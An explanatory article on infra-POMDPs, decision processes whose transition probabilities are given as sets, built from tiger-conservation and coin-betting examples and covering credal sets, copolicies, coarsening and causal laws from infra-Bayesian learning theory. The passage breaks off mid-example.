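# Infra-POMDPs: partially observable decision problems with imprecise transition probabilities

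## Why would an agent describe its world with sets of probabilities?

An infra-POMDP models a decision problem in which an agent acts step by step, sees only part of its surroundings, and knows the probabilities that govern them only within limits. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which according to *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) is the standard model for decisions under chance and incomplete information. An ordinary POMDP has one exact probability for each transition between states of the world, whereas an infra-POMDP has a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans against the least favourable one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the theory of AI alignment, study such models within infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complex for them to model exactly.

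### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel, a loss function and a discount. The transition kernel assigns each state and action a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect this distribution. The loss function assigns each state and action a number between 0 and 1, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later losses count for less.

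*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, part of Brittany Gelb's introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, gives the example of a population of Sumatran tigers. The population is either extant or extinct, and each year a conservation group either pays for patrols against poachers or does nothing. The chance of extinction within the year is 0.06 with patrols, and 0.2 without them if the subpopulations are poorly connected. An extinct population stays extinct. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for a year of patrols, 1 for a year without tigers, and 0 for any other year. The total loss is (1 − γ)(L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …), where Lₜ is the loss at step t and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let V be the expected total loss starting from a year in which the tigers are extant. Permanent patrols give V = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.06 + 0.94V), so V is about 0.42. The same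 calculation gives about 0.64 for permanent inaction, so the group should pay for the patrols.

In a POMDP the agent cannot see the state, but it receives observations, which the model relates to states. Suppose the conservation group sees only whether its cameras photographed a tiger that year, and that the cameras detect a surviving population in seven years out of ten. After one year with no patrols and no photograph, Bayes' rule gives a probability of extinction of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.45. A probability distribution over the hidden states is called a belief, and solving a POMDP is equivalent to solving a fully visible MDP whose states are beliefs. Calculating beliefs requires exact probabilities for the transitions and the cameras, which *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* identifies as a key assumption of the usual planning methods.

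Three more terms come from *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, another part of Gelb's sequence. A history is a finite sequence of actions and observations, such as patrols, photograph, patrols, no photograph. A policy is a rule that turns each history into an action, or into probabilities over actions. An environment is a function that takes a history and the next action, but no states, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A POMDP with exact probabilities determines one environment, because summing over the hidden states gives the probability of each observation. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, and therefore the expected loss.

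### What a Bayesian agent has to assume

An agent that does not know its environment has to learn while it acts. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it considers possible, and revises it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the tigers' annual extinction risk without patrols is either 0.2 or, if the subpopulations are better connected, 0.08, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. If the group can see the population and it survives ten years without patrols, the probability of that outcome is about 0.11 in the first environment and 0.43 in the second, so the agent now gives the second environment a probability of about 0.80. A Bayes-optimal policy minimises the expected loss averaged over the prior.

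David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's theorem on the merging of opinions supports this recipe. If the prior gives the true environment positive probability, however small (a "grain of truth"), the agent's predictions come to match the true probabilities of what it will see under the policy it follows. It may stay wrong about what it would have seen under another policy. The theorem does not apply without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses.

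In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb illustrates the failure with a coin. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed, unknown bias, with a uniform prior over biases from 0 to 1. After n flips with h heads, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip lands heads. If the flips actually alternate strictly between heads and tails, every one of the agent's hypotheses is false. A false set of hypotheses can still be harmless in the sense that the agent's prediction settles at 1/2, which is as good as any fixed bias can do.

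Gelb's other sequence starts with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails, and each later run is also twice as long as the one before. At the end of every run of heads, the rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3, and the next run is all tails. At the end of a long run of tails, it gives heads a probability close to 1/3, and the next run is all heads. The posterior still keeps narrowing, because its width depends mostly on the number of flips. After 2,047 flips, the agent puts the bias at 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.010. After the next 2,048 flips, all tails, it puts the bias at 0.333 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The new estimate is more than thirty of the earlier standard deviations away from the old one. For about the first third of that run of tails, the agent still rated heads more likely. More data does not fix this, because each new run is twice as long,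 and so is the stretch of wrong predictions.

Anyone who spots the pattern can add it to the prior, which fixes the problem for this sequence. But every prior has some sequence that it predicts badly. One such sequence always takes the outcome to which the prior assigns the lower probability, given the flips so far. Producing it requires running the agent's prediction rule at every step, so the sequence is at least as hard to compute as the agent's predictions. The question is then whether real environments are that complex.

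### Why the true world is missing from the list

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that no set of hypotheses an agent could feasibly compute with will include a complete description of the world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems of comparable or greater complexity.

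Kosoy gave the reasoning behind this in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent itself, and the agent is then too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. Self-reference also creates a paradox, because an agent that hears a prediction of its own next action can do the opposite. Kosoy summarizes the problem by saying that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. Every hypothesis they have satisfies this belief, so they assign it probability one, and no evidence can then change it.

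The problem arises for any AI that runs on hardware inside the world it is learning about, and for any agent that modifies itself and so needs some model of itself. It also arises between agents. If one agent has a perfect model of another, the second cannot have a perfect model of the first, because that model would include a perfect model of the second agent.

A commenter on Gelb's essay objects that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to every network, and the number is either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to one another or the size of the largest group with no links among them. An efficient learner probably cannot compute either number in general. But it can identify the rule with one query, because on a network of n nodes with every link present, the first rule gives n and the second gives 1. Someone replied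 that the example is valid but such cases are contrived. They argued that people could hardly specify a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe. The objection shows that the world's complexity alone does not prove that learning will fail. The case for non-realizability therefore rests on the reply's claim about what people can write down and agents can learn. That claim is a judgement of plausibility, though it is hard to dispute for an agent in the open world.

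Another option is to assume that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable long-run distribution. Some guarantees then hold even for a misspecified prior (one that gives the truth probability zero). Kosoy regards this assumption as too strong for realistic cases, because the interesting things in the physical world happen before it reaches equilibrium. The assumption also fails for the coin with doubling runs, which never settles into a stable distribution.

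### A bet on a coin

Infra-Bayesianism changes what counts as a hypothesis. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands heads with some probability p between 0.4 and 0.7, but has no grounds for thinking any value in that range more likely than another. The agent assigns no probabilities to the values in that range, which differs from assigning them with low confidence. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline to bet. Its loss is 0 if it wins the bet, 1 if it loses, and 0.5 if it declines.

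| Choice | Expected loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1 − p | 0.6, at p = 0.4 |
| Bet on tails | p | 0.7, at p = 0.7 |
| Decline | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses the option whose largest expected loss is smallest, so it declines. Tossing its own fair coin to pick a side wouldn't help, because the largest expected loss would also be 0.5. If the agent learned that p is at least 0.55, the largest expected loss from betting on heads would drop to 0.45, and it would bet.

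The coin's possible distributions form a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its endpoints, so a worst case exists. "Convex" means it contains every mixture of its members, so an agent that allows probabilities of both 0.4 and 0.7 must also allow a coin drawn at random from two such coins. Adding mixtures never changes the decision, because the expected loss of a mixture lies between the expected losses of the distributions it mixes.

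A Bayesian who spreads a prior evenly over the same range gets p = 0.55 and bets on heads, with an expected loss of 0.45. If the true value is 0.7, the Bayesian's expected loss is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the cautious agent, but it rises to 0.6 if the true value is 0.4. The cautious agent gives up the chance of a lower loss to guarantee that its expected loss won't exceed the figure it calculated, as long as the true distribution lies in the set.

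That guarantee matters more when the unknown part of the world is another agent. Gelb gives an example with two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of the answer "yes". A predictor called Omega asks Bob one of them, and Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet does not influence the truth. Whichever question he is asked, his model gives one of the answers a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least five cents by betting on it. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would have been right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses an average of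 47.5 cents a round.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the story, has a credal set containing every joint distribution that gives the answers their correct probabilities, and she assumes nothing about which question Omega will ask. For any plan that includes a bet, the set contains a distribution in which Omega asks the question that the plan gets wrong, making the expected payoff negative. Refusing pays zero, so she refuses. Bob could also avoid the loss, as Gelb notes, by dropping the assumption that his bet doesn't affect the truth, but he would then believe in a very odd causal structure.

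### Partial hypotheses

Ingrid's credal set is a partial hypothesis, which describes some regularities in the world and leaves the rest open. Kosoy's example on AXRP is the hypothesis that every second bit in an infinite sequence is zero. The matching credal set contains every probability distribution that gives this pattern probability one, whatever it implies about the other bits. Those bits may follow a rule that no computer could work out.

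Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in such a set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the bits in between. If those bits are too complex for the agent to compute, the predictions can be wrong in the same way as the coin predictions above. Keeping the whole set preserves the claim about every second bit without making any claim about the others.

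An infra-Bayesian agent can hold many such sets, each representing a partial hypothesis (every second bit is zero, every second bit is one, every second bit follows the binary digits of pi), with an ordinary prior over them. Kosoy describes this as working like Bayesianism, except that each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions instead of a single one. If the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent should learn this and use the regularity. The exact standard for learning involves regret, a measure of how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed had it known the right hypothesis.

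The prior also limits how pessimistic the agent is. The agent takes the worst case only among the probabilities that each hypothesis allows, and a hypothesis can cap the chance of a disaster. A hypothesis under which every policy does equally badly doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected loss.

### Origins and names

Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues trace them to imprecise probability, where Isaac Levi's 1980 work helped establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent belief, and Peter Walley's 1991 book became one of the standard foundations. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published work on robust MDPs, in which an agent that can observe the state plans against a set of possible transition probabilities. Kosoy and Appel began publishing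 on infra-Bayesianism in 2020, as part of Kosoy's research agenda for AI alignment. Kosoy told Filan that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea, and that what is new is the link to reinforcement learning theory, along with some generalisations of the credal set. The Alignment Forum's entry *Infra-Bayesianism* also describes the theory as building on imprecise probability, with the aim of solving the problem of misspecified priors.

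The prefix "infra" comes from the version with rewards, in which the agent judges a policy by the infimum, or lowest value, of its expected reward over the set. With losses, the worst case is the supremum, or highest value, so authors who use losses write "supra". *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's sequence, defines the expected loss over a set as the maximum over its members and calls the models supra-POMDPs. The two conventions differ only in sign. If reward is one minus loss, the bet on heads with a worst-case loss of 0.6 has a guaranteed expected reward of 0.4. The name infra-POMDP can therefore serve for both.

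## What is an infra-POMDP?

An infra-POMDP has a credal set wherever an ordinary POMDP has a single distribution, including over the starting state. It is easiest to define first with states that the agent can see, then with hidden ones.

### Visible states

*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* defines an infra-MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, A, T, L, γ). S is the set of states, s₀ the initial state, A the set of actions, L the loss function and γ the discount, as in an ordinary MDP. Only the transition map T differs. In an MDP, T maps S × A to ΔS, the set of probability distributions on S. In an infra-MDP, T maps S × A to □S, the set of credal sets on S.

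In Gelb's tiger example, conservationists estimate that the yearly extinction risk without patrols is 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%. They can't easily measure connectivity, which shifts over time with factors such as the supply of prey. They can say only that it stays between 25% and 50%, so the risk in any year is between 0.08 and 0.2. With patrols, the population is predictable enough for a single estimate.

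| State this year | Action | Probability of being extinct next year |
|---|---|---|
| Extant | Patrol | 0.06 |
| Extant | Do nothing | Anything in [0.08, 0.2] |
| Extinct | Either | 1 |

The first and third rows are credal sets with a single member. The second contains every distribution whose extinction probability lies in the interval.

Each state and action has its own credal set, and a choice from one set puts no limit on the choice from another. Operations researchers call this property (s,a)-rectangularity. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes it as hedging against an adversary that chooses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The property can lose information about how probabilities are related. Suppose half-strength patrols always halve the tigers' risk without patrols. The risk without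 patrols then determines the risk with half-strength patrols, but an infra-MDP has to give half-strength patrols their own interval, [0.04, 0.1]. It therefore allows a risk of 0.1 with half-strength patrols alongside a risk of 0.08 with none, which the group knows is impossible.

A small example in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* shows how much such a link can matter. One unknown number p governs the results of two actions. If p can take a different value after each action, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of only 30, but if p is fixed before the agent acts, the agent can guarantee 150. In an infra-MDP, this timing doesn't matter because each action has its own separate set of distributions. Fixing one distribution per action in advance leaves the same options open as waiting to see the action.

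### Hidden states

The tiger problem originally had hidden states. Gelb adapted it from *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, 2008), which studied species that become harder to detect as they decline, so a manager may be protecting animals that are no longer there. The manager in that model can manage the habitat, survey it or do nothing, according to the review *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*. A simpler version keeps Gelb's two actions and adds the yearly cameras from earlier, at no cost. Their detection probability of 0.7 is invented for illustration, and they never record a tiger when the population is extinct.

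An infra-POMDP has eight parts, (S, Θ₀, A, O, T, B, L, γ).

| Part | What it is | In the tiger example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Set of states | Extant with a photograph, extant without one, extinct |
| Θ₀ | Initial credal set over the states | One distribution, which makes "extant with a photograph" certain |
| A | Set of actions | Patrol, do nothing |
| O | Set of observations | Photograph, no photograph |
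| T | Transition map, S × A → □S | See below |
| B | Observation map, S → O | "Photograph" for the first state, "no photograph" for the other two |
| L | Loss function, S × A → [0, 1] | 1 if extinct, otherwise 0.1 for patrols and 0 for doing nothing |
| γ | Discount | 0.9 |

The observation map B is deterministic, so each state produces exactly one observation. To model cameras that miss a surviving population three years in ten, we make the observation part of the state, which is why the table has two extant states. Chance then enters only through T. With patrols, the population survives with probability 0.94, and the cameras detect it with probability 0.7 if it survives, so the three states have probabilities 0.658, 0.282 and 0.06. Without patrols, an extinction risk of p gives them probabilities 0.7(1 − p), 0.3(1 − p) and p. The credal set is the line segment from (0.644, 0.276, 0.08),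 where p = 0.08, to (0.56, 0.24, 0.2), where p = 0.2.

Gelb states the general rule, which is to replace S with S × O, the set of state-observation pairs. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* proves that the same step works when the observation probabilities are themselves uncertain. For instance, if the cameras' detection rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the credal set for an unpatrolled year would be a quadrilateral instead of a segment. Assuming that B is deterministic therefore loses no generality, although it can multiply the number of states by the number of observations.

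The initial credal set Θ₀ represents uncertainty about the starting state. In the table it has one member, because the group begins with a fresh photograph. A group that takes over a reserve without records could use the set of all distributions over the three states. If old reports put the probability of extinction at no more than 0.1, it could use the set of distributions that satisfy this limit.

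The loss depends on the hidden state, so the agent may not know how much loss it incurs. The conservation group incurs a loss of 1 in every year without tigers, but it can't distinguish such a year from one in which tigers were present but not photographed. A modeller who wants the agent to know its losses has to include them in the observations.

Gelb calls such a model "crisp" because its sets are credal sets. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* models worlds that predict what the agent will do, using a fuzzy version in which a distribution's probabilities may sum to less than one.

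### How nature fills the gaps

The probability of a history in an infra-POMDP depends on the agent's policy and on which distribution is selected from each set. In the theory, "nature" makes this selection. Nature is a name for whatever settles the probabilities in the real world, such as weather, prey, poachers or another machine. It need not be hostile. The agent prepares for nature's worst choice because it has no probabilities for the choices.

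A copolicy is a rule for making these selections. Formally, it is a map σ from finite sequences of states and actions to distributions over states. For the empty sequence, σ must return a member of Θ₀, and for a sequence ending in state s and action a, it must return a member of T(s, a). At each step, the agent receives the observation B(s) of the current state s, and its policy produces an action a. The agent incurs the loss L(s, a), the copolicy selects a distribution from T(s, a) based on the history so far, and the next state is drawn from that distribution.

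A copolicy and B together determine one environment, as an ordinary POMDP does. In the tiger example, the probability that the first unpatrolled year ends without a photograph is 0.44 under a copolicy that always selects a risk of 0.2, and 0.356 under one that always selects 0.08. A policy's worst-case expected loss is its largest expected total loss under any copolicy. The environments from all the copolicies together generate a causal law, the form in which infra-Bayesian learners represent a hypothesis.

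The model is Markov in the sense that the permitted set depends only on the current state and action. But the choice from the set may depend on the whole history, so the process the agent faces need not be Markov or follow the same rule every year. Suppose poachers read the group's annual report, and more of them come after a year of good photographs. Without patrols, the extinction risk might then be 0.2 after two photographs in a row and 0.1 otherwise. No MDP on the three tiger states describes this exactly, because the risk depends on an observation from the year before. But some copolicy reproduces it, because the risk stays within [0.08, 0.2]. Some copolicy would also reproduce a risk that stayed within this interval but followed the prey supply in a way that no computer could predict.

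An environment is consistent with the model, and the model is true, if the environment's behaviour always stays inside the permitted sets. A true model can leave almost everything about the environment unspecified, but whatever it does specify must hold. For example, the tiger model allows only a risk of 0.06 for a patrolled population, so it is false if the risk is 0.05 in wet years and 0.07 in dry ones. Replacing 0.06 with the interval [0.05, 0.07] would make the model true but would weaken the guarantee for patrols.

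Copolicies don't need to randomise between distributions, because a credal set already contains every mixture of its members.

A copolicy can also use the hidden states, which the agent cannot observe. Researchers in formal verification, who call these models robust POMDPs, often treat nature's knowledge as a separate modelling choice. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) gives the environment its own observation map, which may hide part of the state from it too. The closest match to Gelb's definition is the "one-sided" robust POMDP in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026), where only the agent has a partial view. There the environment selects from the permitted set using the past states and the agent's latest action, whereas Gelb's copolicies can also use earlier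 actions. Gelb's choice to let nature see the states is cautious, because hiding them would remove some of nature's strategies, which can lower the agent's worst-case loss but never raise it.

### Two years without patrols

Treating the extinction risk as an interval differs from treating it as a fixed but unknown number, and both differ from putting a prior on it. Suppose the group can see whether the tigers survive and does nothing for two years. If the risk is p₁ in the first year and p₂ in the second, the population dies out in the second year with probability (1 − p₁)p₂.

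A Bayesian who gives the values 0.08 and 0.2 equal prior weight averages two cases, with p₁ = p₂ in each. Someone who believes the risk is fixed but unknown also requires p₁ = p₂, but allows any value in the interval and assigns no probabilities to the values. The infra-MDP lets p₁ and p₂ vary separately.

| Model of the risk | Dies out in year 1 | Dies out in year 2 | Survives both years |
|---|---|---|---|
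| Prior, half on 0.08 and half on 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.117 | 0.743 |
| Fixed, unknown value in [0.08, 0.2] | 0.08 to 0.2 | 0.074 to 0.16 | 0.64 to 0.846 |
| Infra-MDP | 0.08 to 0.2 | 0.064 to 0.184 | 0.64 to 0.846 |

The infra-MDP has the widest range for the second year because it allows a safe year followed by a dangerous one (0.92 × 0.2 = 0.184) and the reverse (0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064). The models also differ in what the group can learn. For the Bayesian, survival in the first year is evidence for the lower risk, so the expected risk for the second year falls from 0.14 to 0.136. If the risk were fixed but unknown, the group could estimate it by observing many unpatrolled populations. In the infra-MDP, even after a hundred years of survival, next year's risk could be anywhere in [0.08, 0.2]. An agent with this model as its only hypothesis never narrows the interval, because that would require other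 hypotheses with narrower intervals.

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* distinguishes static uncertainty, where an unknown probability stays fixed, from dynamic uncertainty, where it can change. In its example, a dented blade makes a delivery drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight. Wind also makes the drone drift, but with a probability that changes.

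For the tigers, the distinction doesn't affect the worst case as long as the group can see the population. Extinction is always bad, so the worst case for permanent inaction is a risk of 0.2 every year under either reading, which gives the expected loss of 0.64 calculated earlier. Iyengar proved in 2005 that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same optimal value in every discounted (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP. This is because an agent that sees the state can play optimally without using its memory, and against such an agent, changing the transition probabilities between visits to the same state can't make the worst case worse.

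This argument fails when states are hidden, because the agent has to act on its memory and nature can exploit that. Suppose a ranger must choose in autumn between patrolling the north valley and the south valley, and incurs a loss of 1 for picking the valley without tigers. In spring the ranger finds either clear or blurred tracks, each with probability one half. After clear tracks, the tigers roam all summer. After blurred tracks, they either roam or settle, with equal probability, and the ranger can't tell which. Settled tigers move to the north valley by autumn. Roaming tigers go north with probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and otherwise go south.

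If q is fixed, a good plan for the ranger is to go north after blurred tracks, and after clear tracks to go north with probability 1/4 and south with probability 3/4. The expected loss is 1/2 − q/2 after blurred tracks and 1/4 + q/2 after clear ones, so the average is 3/8 whatever q is. A copolicy, however, allows q to depend on the history. If q = 1/2 after clear tracks and q = 0 after blurred ones, the tigers are equally likely to be in either valley whichever tracks the ranger sees, so every plan has an expected loss of 1/2. The plan above does even worse if q = 1 after clear tracks and q = 0 after blurred ones, with an expected loss of 5/8.

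*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* proves the general point with a different example. The agent can guarantee a reward of 66⅔ if nature's choices are fixed from the start, but only 65½ if they can change. A modeller who knows that the blade is dented therefore gets a lower guarantee by treating the dent like wind, which can change.

An infra-POMDP can still describe the dented blade if the hidden state includes the unknown number and Θ₀ represents the uncertainty about it. For the tigers, each extant state includes a value of p that never changes, the transitions from that state use this value exactly, and Θ₀ contains every distribution over the values from 0.08 to 0.2. Reducing Θ₀ to a single distribution, half on 0.08 and half on 0.2, gives the Bayesian's model. Θ₀ can also be an intermediate set, such as all distributions that give 0.08 a probability of at least one half.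 Putting the number in the hidden state also solves the problem with the half-strength patrols, since one hidden number can set the risks for several actions. An infra-MDP cannot use this method, because its agent would see the number.

### Special cases

If every credal set, including Θ₀, contains exactly one distribution, only one copolicy exists and the model is an ordinary POMDP. If every state produces a different observation and the initial state is known, the model is an infra-MDP. In an intermediate case, which Gelb calls a regular decision process, the agent doesn't see the state but can always deduce it, because each observation is compatible with only one possible next state. The tiger model is not a regular decision process, because a year without a photograph leaves two possible states.

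An imprecise bandit is a repeated choice between options (called arms, after slot machines) in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. Each arm has a credal set of distributions over the loss. The coin bet from earlier, if repeated, is an example with three arms (heads, tails and declining). A bandit needs only one state if the transition map returns the loss together with the next state. In the format above, the loss is a function of the state and action, so the state must record the loss from the last arm chosen. The agent then incurs each loss one round late, which makes no important difference to how fast it can learn.

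## Which hypotheses can an infra-POMDP express?

A model much simpler than the world can still be true of it if its credal sets are wide enough. One can build such a model by merging the states of a detailed MDP.

### Coarsening

Suppose a tiger population without patrols is large, small or extinct, and changes from year to year with these invented probabilities:

| This year | Large next year | Small next year | Extinct next year |
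|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Small | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Extinct | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A conservation group can tell only whether any tigers are left, so its model merges the states "large" and "small" into one state, "extant". A large population stays extant with probability 0.9 and a small one with probability 0.6, so the coarse model assigns the interval [0.6, 0.9] to the probability of staying extant.

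Gelb gives the general recipe. A coarsening map assigns each state of the MDP to a block. For each block and action, the modeller takes the transition distribution of each state in the block, adds up the probabilities of next states that share a block, and forms the smallest closed convex set that contains the resulting distributions. The recipe works directly if all the states in a block have the same loss. If they don't, the modeller can assign the block the largest loss among them.

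The MDP is consistent with the coarse model because credal sets are convex. An observer who knows only that the tigers are extant can infer from the history a probability w that the population is large. The chance of survival is then 0.9w + 0.6(1 − w), which always lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If the population starts out large, the chance is 0.9 in the first year and, as long as the tigers survive, 0.83 in the second and 0.80 in the third, falling towards 0.77. No Markov chain on the two coarse states produces these probabilities, but one of the coarse model's copolicies does. A policy's worst-case expected loss in the coarse model is at least its expected loss under this copolicy, so any upper bound on the worst-case loss also holds for the policy's expected loss in the MDP.

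With a loss of 1 for each year without tigers, no other losses and a discount of 0.9, the coarse model guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.78. The actual expected loss is 0.61 for a population that starts large and 0.75 for one that starts small. If the group instead averaged the two survival probabilities to get 0.75, it would calculate a loss of 0.69, which is too high for the large population and too low for the small one. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares averaging with using intervals. Averaging can put the value above or below that of the original MDP, with no indication of the error. Intervals give a best and a worst value that always enclose the original one, and a narrower gap between them means a more precise model. For the tigers, the best and worst values are 0.47 and 0.78.

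Coarsening makes the results more cautious. The coarse model allows a survival probability of 0.6 every year, which a population that starts large never experiences. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) calls such possibilities spurious behaviours, and finds that they often make the results of interval models overly conservative. They can also change a decision. Suppose patrols cut the extinction risk to 0.06 for a population of either size, but have a loss of 0.45 a year. Permanent patrols then give an expected loss of 0.64. They are better than doing nothing in the coarse model, where doing nothing gives 0.78, even though doing nothing about a large population would give 0.61. Merging all three states would produce a single block with a loss of 1. The model would still be true, but it would guarantee nothing and give no reason to prefer any policy.

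The choice of blocks therefore matters. *Computing Inferences for Large-Scale Continuous-Time Markov Chains by Combining Lumping with Imprecision* (Erreygers and De Bock, 2018) applies the same idea to continuous-time systems with no agent. Erreygers and De Bock warn that merging all the states that agree on the quantity of interest can leave too few states and too much imprecision, so a natural higher-level description of the system is often better. In a small queueing network with an exact mean queue length of 1.273, their method gave bounds of 1.266 and 1.280, compared with 1.251 and 1.386 from an older method. This was a preliminary test on one network, but it shows that a coarse model can be nearly as informative as the original.

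According to Kosoy, an agent can sensibly hold a prior over infra-Bayesian hypotheses even when the exact truth isn't among them, because the class probably contains a coarsening of the truth that is still useful. One can imagine starting with a prior over simple worlds that is too hard to compute with, then replacing each world with a coarser hypothesis that an agent can handle. But this procedure doesn't guarantee that a manageable coarsening will be informative.

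### Causal laws

An agent interacts with the world only through actions and observations, so infra-Bayesian learning theory states hypotheses in those terms. Let D(π, μ) be the probability distribution that a policy π and an environment μ give over destinies, Gelb's name for infinite sequences of actions and observations. A set E of environments generates a crisp causal law Λ, which maps each policy to a credal set:

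Λ(π) = the closed convex hull of {D(π, μ) : μ in E}

For example, in the tiger model with cameras, if a policy starts with a year of patrols, every distribution in its credal set gives a probability of 0.342 that the year ends without a photograph. If the policy starts with a year of inaction, the probability ranges from 0.356 to 0.44.

Because the set E is the same for every policy, an environment can respond to what the agent has done but not to what it would have done in other circumstances.

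Different sets of environments can generate the same law. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, once. Either both buttons are connected to a lamp or neither is. For each button, the law allows any probability that the lamp lights. It would allow the same if exactly one button were connected and it could be either one, because an agent that presses one button never finds out about the other. (Gelb's laws apply to policies that don't randomise, and a policy that tossed a coin between the buttons would reveal the difference.) Gelb calls an environment μ compatible with a law Λ if D(π, μ) belongs to Λ(π) for every policy π. An environment with one connected button is compatible with the law in this example, even though the original set didn't include it. Adding it to the set doesn't affect any policy's worst case, which depends only on Λ(π).

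### From laws to infra-POMDPs and back

Every crisp infra-POMDP gives a causal law through its copolicies. Gelb proves that the reverse also holds, so that every crisp causal law comes from some crisp infra-POMDP. The proof constructs one from the law:

| Part | Construction |
|---|---|
| State | A pair (μ, h), where μ is an environment compatible with the law and h is the history so far |
| Initial credal set | All distributions over pairs with an empty history |
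| Transition | After action a, μ gives the probabilities of the next observation o. The next state is (μ, h followed by a and o) |
| Observation | The last observation in h |

The environment μ is hidden and never changes. Each transition has a single distribution, so nature's only choice is the starting distribution over environments.

This model gives back the law because, for every policy π, the model's credal set equals Λ(π). The credal set contains everything in Λ(π) because Nature can start with any environment in E. Nature can also start with other compatible environments or a mixture of them, but this adds nothing outside Λ(π). A compatible environment's distribution belongs to Λ(π) by definition, and since Λ(π) is convex, it also contains their mixtures.

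Hidden states thus let a modeller replace imprecise transitions with imprecision about the initial state. In the ranger example, this replacement keeps the ranger's loss at 1/2, even though nature now chooses in advance. Nature chooses an environment, which can specify a different response to every history, such as q = 1/2 after clear tracks and q = 0 after blurred ones. The loss fell to 3/8 in the earlier version because nature had to fix a single number q.

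The construction needs a vast number of states. In the simplest tiger model, the group can see whether the population is extant, and the risk without patrols lies in [0.08, 0.2]. Over five years, there are 31 situations in which nature has to choose a risk, because the choice may depend on the years in which the group patrolled before. Even if nature uses only the two ends of the interval, it has 2³¹ plans, or more than two billion, whereas the original model has two states. The construction therefore shows what infra-POMDPs can express, but it is impractical for computation.

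The trade adds far fewer states when nature has only a few plans. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) considers experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird species. Each expert supplies a complete POMDP, and the manager wants a policy that does well whichever expert is right. The paper combines these into one POMDP whose hidden state records the correct expert, and which starts from a set of beliefs instead of a single belief. For three experts with three states each, the combined POMDP needs only 21 states, including some extra ones for the first step. Because the correct expert stays the same throughout, existing methods for robust POMDPs, which assume that nature can choose again at each step, would be unsuitable or too conservative.

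Converting a causal law to an infra-POMDP and back recovers the law, but converting an infra-POMDP to its law and back usually doesn't recover the original model. For example, the tiger model with cameras has three states, but the model constructed from its law has infinitely many. A causal law also leaves out anything that never affects the observations, including hidden losses. Unless the observations include the loss, two infra-POMDPs can have the same law but different optimal policies.

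### What visible states cannot express

An infra-MDP also gives a causal law, but not every causal law comes from an infra-MDP. The simplest reason is that when each observation is the state, the permitted set can depend only on the latest observation and action. Letting the state contain the whole history removes this limit. That is enough when probabilities are exact, because a POMDP then determines a single environment, but with credal sets some laws still can't be expressed.

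Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.7. The agent doesn't know which, but knows that the probability is the same for every flip. The first two rows of the table give the probabilities for two flips in each case.

| Probability of heads | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 both times | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 both times | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
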